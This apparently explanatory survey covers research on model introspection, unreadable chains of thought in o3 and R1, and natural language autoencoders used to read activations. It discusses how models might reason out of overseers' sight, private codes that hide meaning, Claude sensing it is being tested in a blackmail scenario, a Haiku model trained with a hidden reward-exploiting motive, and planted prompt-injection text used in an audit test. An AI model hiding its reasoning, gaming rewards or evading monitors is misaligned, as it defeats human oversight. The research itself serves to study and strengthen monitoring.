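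To test whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that only they can use, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted itself no better than the other model predicted it, which it could do without privileged access. Earlier results conflict, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed.

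In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a hint, using labels based on its behaviour before training. The training slightly changed that behaviour, so some labels became wrong. In those cases, the model's explanations still matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

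This happened only when the training also penalized changes in the model's ordinary answers. Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one prompt into another. When a copy shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to share some of the computation that produces the answer, at least for a narrow set of questions that the model was trained on.

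### Why a successful edit may not name the cause

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the original reason for it. Enough added praise would make almost any review positive, whatever had made it negative. Smaller edits can also mislead. In the randomNum case, Gemma gave the right range about 13% of the time with the original names, 83% when only "max" was replaced and 93% when only "min" was. An explanation that cited "max" alone would pass the test, even though the error depended mostly on the two names appearing together.

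Training on correct explanations can also teach a model to guess the right report from other clues, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls a causal bypass. The paper describes models that learned to report an internal signal without using it. Intervening on the models during training reduced the problem, but this method requires access to the model's internals and a signal that researchers already know how to change.

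Karvonen and colleagues also trained their models to explain their behavior in their own words, which is harder still. When asked about its moral judgments, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of cases where it hadn't. On the CHIVE experiments, the new explanations helped weaker models predict Qwen's behavior but made stronger models' predictions worse, because many of the specific causes given in the explanations were wrong.

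## Do unreadable chains of thought mean something to the model that writes them?

A model writes its chain of thought before reaching an answer and then works from it, whereas it usually explains a decision after making it. To multiply 23 by 47, for example, a model might write "23 × 40 = 920" and "23 × 7 = 161", then add the two products. By the time it writes the sum, both products are part of its input. Each step is therefore a small round trip, in which the model writes down an intermediate result and then reads it back. The text doesn't have to contain everything, since the model can also use its activations from earlier positions. But those activations pass through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last has to go through the text.

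In this round trip, the model does both the writing and the reading. If it wrote "overshadow" for 920 and read the word back as 920, it would still arrive at 1,081, but a person reading along would not know how.

Some OpenAI models write strange things in their chains of thought. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes the reasoning model o3 writing "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another passage, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times and then writes "Ok I'm going insane." Other usages are only slightly odd, such as "watchers" for people who might be reading the reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from a later model, GPT-5, that includes the line "Ear illusions."

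### Fourteen models and a truncation test

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for unreadable reasoning in 14 reasoning models, using another AI model to grade how hard each chain of thought was to read. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably easier to read. Reasoning was less readable on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, in larger ones.

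Jose tested whether the unreadable passages mattered by prefilling, which means putting text into the model's own turn and having the model continue from there. Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the unreadable parts contributed to the answers.

That doesn't follow from the truncation alone. A model that has worked out 920 but not yet 161 will do worse if it has to answer at that point, even if the missing part was in plain English. The test needs a control in which readable chains lose as much text. Jose also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and accuracy, although the two were related on many individual questions, with more readable chains doing better on some and worse on others.

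### The same model on another server

The R1 results had a more basic problem. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting open models. The blogger nostalgebraist had often used R1 the same way and found its reasoning long but fluent, unless the host had set the model up badly. A bad setup could produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", which can also appear in the final answer. Jose's examples looked like token soup, including one that contained the words "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products".

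In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code with a different host. Both runs used the same 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, without the answer choices, and sampled three chains per question. GPT-4o graded the chains, giving higher scores to less readable text.

| | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
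| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain from the new host scored above 5. (Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of chains were highly illegible, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the shared data.) Both hosts seem to have run R1 with the same reduced numerical precision, so precision is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

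The accuracy figures make the rerun persuasive. If the strange text had been an efficient private language, the host that produced it should have answered at least as accurately as the new one. On the questions with the least readable chains in the original run, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. This comparison is somewhat biased against the original host, because choosing questions by its worst chains also selects cases where it did worse by chance. The overall figures in the table don't have this bias.

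Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing", accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, and said that the paper didn't properly support some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had given inflated scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose still found the truncation result interesting and thought, without much confidence, that the QwQ results depended less on the host. Jose added that unreadable reasoning could help a model somewhat and still be worse than readable reasoning. The blogger agreed that this was possible but suspected, without having tested it, that R1's gibberish was useless.

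*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar difficulties in reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models. Different AI graders also gave inconsistent scores, and the researcher suspected that they were reacting to things like Chinese words that made sense in context. In a prefill test, the researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought and measured how often it then answered correctly. Less readable chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length, so it isn't good evidence for a useful private language.

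Faulty hosting can't explain o3's vocabulary, because it appears in transcripts that OpenAI helped produce. On one chemistry question, nostalgebraist got rambling but ordinary English from R1, while o3 wrote lines such as "But vantage illusions parted."

### Where odd words could come from

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer. Let x be the question, z the chain of thought and y the correct answer. The expected reward is the average, over all questions, of

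π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where π gives the model's probabilities. The sum covers every possible chain of thought, and nothing in it rewards chains that people can read. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training allows a model's language to drift without limit, whereas training on a fixed set of written examples doesn't. As with the swapped words in the apple-and-knife example, though, a proof that drift would go unpunished doesn't show that it happens.

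They also prove a stronger result, that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers may be unable to keep chains of thought easy to monitor without losing performance. But their definition of drift is too broad for that conclusion. They measure it as

E[ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

where P is the distribution of human language and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly π predicts what people would write. This covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 0.37, even if it reasons exactly as people do when they reach the same answer. At 99.9999% its drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as mistakes become rarer. By this measure, a model drifts simply by being more reliable than people.

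Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept the human reasoning and still answered correctly would have to be interpreting that reasoning differently. A model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow but seldom come up with themselves.

If odd words appear during training, they might be useful shorthand. 1a3orn describes how a model could start using a normal word in a slightly different sense, as o3 does with "watchers", and move further from English as the new sense proves useful.

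The words could also be a by-product of training that serves no purpose. Since reinforcement learning rewards every token in a successful attempt, a model that happens to repeat "illusions" after a good piece of reasoning may learn to do both. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers who published the o3 transcripts, later reported that a version of o3 from before its safety training already used unusual terms but produced far fewer long repetitions. This suggests that o3 didn't learn the repetitions in order to solve problems, but it leaves open what role, if any, the individual terms played.

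A third possibility is that the words work as filler. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so even a meaningless word could allow more computation. 1a3orn suggests that a burst of nonsense might also help a model get unstuck. After "Ok I'm going insane", o3 wrote "Let's step back" and continued more coherently.

These explanations make different predictions. 1a3orn gives those for removing a shorthand or leftovers, and the rest follow from how each explanation works.

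| Explanation | Remove the odd text | Paraphrase it | Give it to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls a lot | Accuracy falls, unless the paraphraser understands it | Little help, unless the reader shares the shorthand |
| Leftovers of training | Little or no change | Little or no change | No help |
| Filler for computation | Accuracy falls | Little change if the length stays the same | No help from the words themselves |
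| Faulty hosting | No change or an improvement | No change or an improvement | No help, and possibly some harm |

In practice the rows overlap. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, written before the rerun, Jose suggested that leftover words might become mildly useful because the model is used to reasoning around them. If so, removing them would lower accuracy a little, but so would any other change that made the text unfamiliar to the model.

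### Removing or rewording the reasoning

A removal test can also fail to find an effect because the model didn't need any of its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, cutting the reasoning short left the probabilities of a model's answers essentially unchanged. The answer was in effect determined before the reasoning began. On such a task, deleting "marinade" would make no difference even if the word meant something to the model.

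This problem may grow. Frontier models of late 2026 still write out much of their reasoning, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that they can do more reasoning without writing it down as their base models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. A tester should therefore first choose problems that the model can't solve without its chain of thought, then delete the strange words from some chains and an equal number of ordinary words from others.

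Another option is to paraphrase the reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a version in which a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning after every step or every few steps, removing anything people can't clearly interpret, and the model continues from the rewritten text. If the model's performance and behaviour stay the same, it probably doesn't depend on unreadable reasoning. But as with the swapped words, a hidden meaning could survive the paraphrase.

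A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because models without practice at reading paraphrased reasoning do moderately worse anyway. In an exploratory test, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics by 7%, even without any paraphrasing.

The same researchers avoided this by training on paraphrases. They took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. They then trained one copy of the underlying base model to write the reworded chains and another to write the originals. The two were almost equally accurate, so the model needed little or nothing from the exact wording of the originals. They also trained a weaker base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, which is evidence that filler doesn't generally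 explain why long reasoning helps, although a model might learn to use filler if training rewarded it.

Claude's chains of thought were already readable, so this evidence doesn't settle what o3's words do in its reasoning. It does show that a model can reason well in text whose wording can change freely.

### Giving the reasoning to another reader

The blogger nostalgebraist also asked o3, in a fresh context, to work out the meaning of "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim". The model treated the phrase as a puzzle, counting letters, looking for synonyms and trying to shift the alphabet. At one point it repeated the phrase over and over, without noting any connection between its own behaviour and the words it was trying to decode.

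o3 couldn't translate the unusual words when asked, which is weak evidence against their having stable meanings. The evidence is weak partly because OpenAI's models write their reasoning in a separate channel from the conversation, and a word might have an effect there that it doesn't have in a user's message. A model can also use a word it can't explain. Janus-Pro, for example, drew shapes from made-up words that it couldn't define. A better test would give the model a complete chain of thought, including the unusual words, and measure whether those words helped it finish the problem.

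Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did this on a large scale with other readers. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer opening portions of each chain and had them finish the problem. If μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after seeing the first x% of a chain, the main score is the average over all the cut-off points X:

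U = (1 / |X|) × Σ μ(x)

The table shows seven of the 12 models. A rank of 1 means the most helpful or the shortest chains.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helpfulness | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
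| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

R1 and QwQ, two of the models Jose had singled out for unreadable reasoning, wrote some of the most helpful chains. Small models from Microsoft and Meta are unlikely to share a private language with them, so most of what these chains contain must be in ordinary language. However, Roytburg and colleagues scored only problems that the large models had answered correctly, which are the easier ones, where Jose's results would predict the least gibberish.

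Roytburg and colleagues' main claim is that the most accurate models write the least helpful chains. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but the overall ranks of the 12 models give only about −0.17. GPT-OSS-120B fits the claim, while Kimi and R1 are near the top on both measures. Length seems to matter more than accuracy, since the four most helpful models also wrote the four longest chains. Adjusting for length changed the ranking, but the old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.73. GPT-OSS-120B's chains may be less helpful because they leave out steps that a small model needs and it doesn't, which wouldn't require any word to have a private meaning.

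In mathematics, helpful chains were also easier to check, in that Phi-3-Mini was more often right when it flagged one as wrong. On the science questions, this link disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science. All the readers were models rather than people.

A chain of thought can help another model for reasons that have little to do with understanding it. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared readers that had to answer at once with readers that could continue reasoning. Some of the benefit came from copying an answer already in the chain, some from using the chain as a guide, and some from what the reader could do anyway. Roytburg and colleagues checked for copying by leaving out every portion that already contained the answer, and the models still ranked in a similar order.

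If models had private conventions, closely related models would be the most likely to share them. *CoT-X* (2025) found that reasoning transferred better within model families than between them, and attributed this to more compatible formats, though similar skills and training data would have the same effect. Transfer also depended on direction, with Qwen3 models making better use of R1's reasoning than R1 models did of Qwen3's.

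Sullivan and Koller trained the same model several times on the same problems and found that each run developed its own habits of language. In one example, a small Llama model's reasoning confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Swapping chains between runs would test whether these habits carry meaning. If each run did better with its own chains than with equally good chains from the other runs, a private convention would be a serious possibility. Outsiders can do this with open models, but not with o3 or GPT-5, because OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning.

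## Can a round trip through English show what an activation means?

Models can do some of their reasoning in their activations without writing it in a chain of thought. Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder to try to read this reasoning. It turns an activation into an English explanation, then reconstructs the activation from that explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method and tested it on several Claude models. Later studies have found that the explanations can be far less accurate than the reconstruction scores suggest.

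### Three copies of one model

The method starts with three copies of the same model:

1. The target model reads a text. Its weights stay frozen, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers insert h where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
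3. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads the explanation, and a simple learned formula converts its last activation into ĥ, an estimate of h.

Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. Because the researchers scale the vectors to length 1, the distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

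FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose guessing the average gives an error of 0.5. If the reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.925, their error is 0.15 and the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and Anthropic's pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model it was copied from never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be thinking about at each point. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the guesses. Claude saw only the texts, so its guesses mostly describe what the text says and how it might continue. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3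 to 0.4.

During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer earns a higher reward when its explanations help the reconstructor get closer to h, while the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from the new explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its warm-start style. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text even as the score rose. Like the networks that came to use "punk" for a child, the two copies train together, so they could also develop private conventions.

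### What the explanations revealed about Claude

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

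The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. When Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor convert the original and edited explanations into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

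This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. Its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude gave even numbers when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference vector made Claude give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice but doubt that it has to be a belief. The added vector might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

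In another test, an automated auditor had to find a motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model exploited known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model.

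Some explanations named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about these flaws. The autoencoder's training text did not mention the study, but the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the study's name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation.

### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Developers test a model's safety in staged situations, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects a test. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention any suspicion, but an English explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

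To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In seven of the 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts even though Claude never voiced a suspicion.

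One explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so false alarms are likely. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). But real conversations are rarely flagged, which suggests that such errors don't explain most of the flags.

Nobody can directly observe what Claude believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should change. Besides comparing tests with real use, they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measure changed as expected when they pushed the activations. It fell or stayed the same with the more realistic prompts, although several of the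 differences could be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. The activation experiment partly addresses this objection, because the pattern came from comparing a prompt that told Claude it was being tested with a similar control prompt. But Claude can represent the topic of testing without believing it is being tested. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

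The measure can also miss a suspicion that Claude states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read Claude's words. This is partly because it samples only 50 tokens of a long response, but the suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens next to the statement. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading them as measures of how strong or frequent a belief is.

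### Reliable themes and unreliable details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the target model has just read. With Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, work or other entity and 24% of claims about details. An explanation for a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle the passage never mentions.

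Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming findings by other methods. They also list limits that checking won't remove. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An activation might also contain information that no verbalizer can put into words. Explaining each activation takes hundreds of tokens, so covering every token of a long transcript is impractical.

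To test whether the explanations contained hidden codes, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before reconstruction. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but not against swapped meanings, where the explanations use one idea to stand for another.

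### How false can a successful explanation be?

Denamganaï describes a direct test in which two other researchers changed the warm start. They trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final FVEs were similar, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, and 0.7% of the second's.

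Reinforcement learning raised the second pair's share slightly, from 0.08%, but lowered the first pair's from 21%. So better reconstruction didn't require truer explanations. Even Claude's false guesses almost always quoted the end of the text correctly and stayed close to its subject, which probably helped the reconstructor. The false details might also have varied with the text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn.

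Training did remove useless text. When Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the explanations in fewer than 100 training steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave no information about the activation. A false statement can still help to rebuild the activation if it changes with it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much single claims in an explanation affect its reconstruction score. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder and replaced each with a false alternative, leaving everything else unchanged. The original explanations averaged 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

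The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the score responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In a control test, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. An explanation can also convey the same fact in two places, so changing one may have little effect. The other 98% of claims were not necessarily false, since a true claim can be unnecessary for the reconstruction.

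The score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. Paraphrasing the explanation preserved 89% of the score, while blanking out the content words preserved only 4%. Many details may not be in the activation at all. Simple linear classifiers, called probes, recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as accurately as the general subject. The verbalizer was trained on guesses full of quotations and specifics, so it probably supplies details whether or not the activation contains them.

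### Private codes in made-up stories

Dingeto also trained small models on stories generated from a template, so the content of each story was known exactly. In one story, Mia goes to the forest with a compass, then juggles and finds a bead. Dingeto recorded an activation after the story had mentioned Mia, the forest and the compass, but before it mentioned the juggling or the bead. The explanation of that activation scored 0.94 despite getting almost everything wrong.

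| Explanation | Story | Drop in score when the word was changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the one correct word. "Paint" is the most revealing because the template chose the later activity at random, so the activation couldn't contain it. The verbalizer must have used the word to encode something else.

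Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of false code words that mattered to the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words that had mattered still did, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse at interpreting text. The pairs had developed private conventions that used plain English words in grammatical sentences, and round trips can hide such conventions.

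The target models were tiny, and each story used only a few dozen possible words in fixed positions. It may be easier to give "market" a new meaning in such a model than in a large one that uses the word in thousands of contexts.

### Can a reader pick the true account?

An overseer uses explanations to decide what is true, so Denamganaï tested how well readers could do this, rather than testing reconstruction. The relabelling argument had already shown that no reconstruction score can guarantee success. The test used about 95 real chatbot conversations and the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

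For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example, replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". A reader had to rank the true account above the false ones using the explanation of a single activation from near the end of the conversation.

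Some line-ups give away the answer, for example because all the false versions share an odd change. Denamganaï therefore measured how well each reader did with an explanation from a different conversation and computed

gain = (score − score with the wrong explanation) / (1 − score with the wrong explanation)

The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one. A language model reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.615, compared with 0.563 when it was given the wrong ones. The gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the possible improvement of 0.437.

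The table shows the results for Qwen. A reconstructor can act as a reader by turning the explanation and each account into activations and choosing the account whose activations are closest to the explanation's. The third column uses accounts of other conversations as the wrong answers, and chance is 50%. The last two columns show the gains against closely matched false accounts, first with the true account's original wording and then with a paraphrase.

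| Reader | Evidence | Ranks the right conversation higher | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | Explanation | 85.7% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Explanation | 78.6% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | Explanation | 80.6% | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 85.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

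Readers of Qwen's explanations or activations gained 58% to 74% at finding the right conversation, except for a small text-comparison model that did little better than chance. They gained very little at telling a true account from a close false one. Gains on this second task were somewhat larger with Gemma's explanations, at about 25% for the language model and at most 28% for any reader. The reconstructors' advantage mostly disappeared when the true account was paraphrased, so they had been recognising its wording rather than its claims.

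The near-perfect result with the transcript is partly due to the test's design, because the false accounts had to pass a check by a judge that read the same transcript. The test is also harsh on the explanations, since one activation can't be expected to hold every detail of a conversation. Anthropic advises comparing many activations and looking for recurring themes. But an overseer who relies on a single explanation to learn a particular fact is doing roughly what the readers in this test did, and should expect similar results.

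To look for private conventions, Denamganaï compared each autoencoder's own reconstructor with the other's. On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor scored 12 points higher than Qwen's, which suggests a private convention. But the evidence is weak, because Gemma's reconstructor scored 18 points lower than Qwen's when the true accounts were paraphrased. Gemma's reconstructor may also be better at interpreting explanations in general, since it was better than Qwen's own at matching Qwen's explanations to conversations.

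Either way, a private convention can't be the main problem, because even the reconstructors trained together with the verbalizers, which would share any such convention, failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

### Did a hint change the answer?

All of those accounts can be checked against the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show whether a hint caused a model's answer, so Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal that. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without hints such as a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused its answer. In the control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, so their transcripts looked like those where the hint had changed the answer.

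The activations contained some of this information. Given one case of each kind, a probe would rank them correctly about 72% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the benchmark. None of the explanations mentioned a hint. Readers of the explanations or activations gained at most 8%, so they couldn't use most of what the probe could find. These results cover only the position just before the answer, and explanations of other tokens might mention a hint. But they show that an explanation's failure to mention an influence is poor evidence that there was none.

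Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also test whether explanations can reveal that a hint misled a model. They improved results on their auditing tests by letting the verbalizer use several layers and positions and by reducing the number of false claims. Performance on every test rose early in training but fell on some tests with longer training, so an autoencoder with the highest reconstruction score may not be the best one for an audit.

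### A secret word in the activations

The strongest evidence that explanations can reveal something real comes from models trained to hint at a word without ever saying it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained copies of four open models this way, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the word. They then applied the verbalizers released for the original models, without training them further.

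The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. To rule out hints from the text as the verbalizers' source, Torrielli and colleagues looked at prompts that asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. The prompts were identical for all three versions of a model. In these prompts, the explanations named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at 2.8% at most.

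This avoids the problem with the invented Oxford study. These verbalizers came from the original models, which had never learned the secret, so the word had to come from the activation. The explanations also used the word "snow" when the secret was snow, which is evidence against a private convention for these words. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice the right one among many false claims.

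In another test, an attacker had planted instructions in some user messages. Explanations of tokens inside the planted text mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often as explanations of tokens outside it. An auditor may not need to explain every token. On three of four datasets, explaining only 5% of the positions, chosen using the layout of the chat, preserved about 96% of the success rate.

These successes are consistent with the failures in the line-ups. A secret word that influences a whole conversation, or a persistent assumption that the user is Russian, can appear in many explanations, but a detail that distinguishes one account of a conversation from another often doesn't appear in any reliable form.

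### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction. The reward went up, but the separate test of single claims showed no improvement, apparently because the verbalizer had learned to arrange its sentences differently. Dingeto therefore proposes training the target model instead, with a method called RECAP. It adds simple linear predictors that read an activation during training and have to recover chosen content, such as which words appeared recently. The training loss becomes

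L = L_text + w × L_content

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_content is the predictors' error and w sets how much that error counts. The target model learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a probe can read. Dingeto tests this with new probes, since the original predictors could have developed a convention of their own with the model.

In the template stories, this almost eliminated the problem. Explanations from new verbalizers correctly included nearly all the chosen content that had appeared before the activation, and no run produced a private code. The explanation for the story about Mia now included the forest and the compass, but what she would find later was still made up.

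The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected almost perfectly which ones had appeared, and any loss in ordinary text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. But only 44% of the words in the verbalizer's explanations were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP, and false words that mattered to the reconstruction became less common but did not disappear. The probe was a better source than the explanation and could be used to check it. Given a true and a false claim about the chosen words, the probe ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

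Dingeto also tested the probe by replacing true words in the explanations with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. These edits avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused. The probe still separated true words from false ones about 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

The protection has to continue throughout training. After 250 steps without the extra predictors, most of the improvement was gone, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Dingeto also found that changing the part of the activation that held the chosen content barely affected the model's behaviour, so finding the content with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

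RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set, so developers have to decide in advance what they will want to check. They could hardly have listed a model's assumption that an English-speaking user was really Russian. Anthropic's researchers noticed it because it appeared in the explanations, although they hadn't asked about it.
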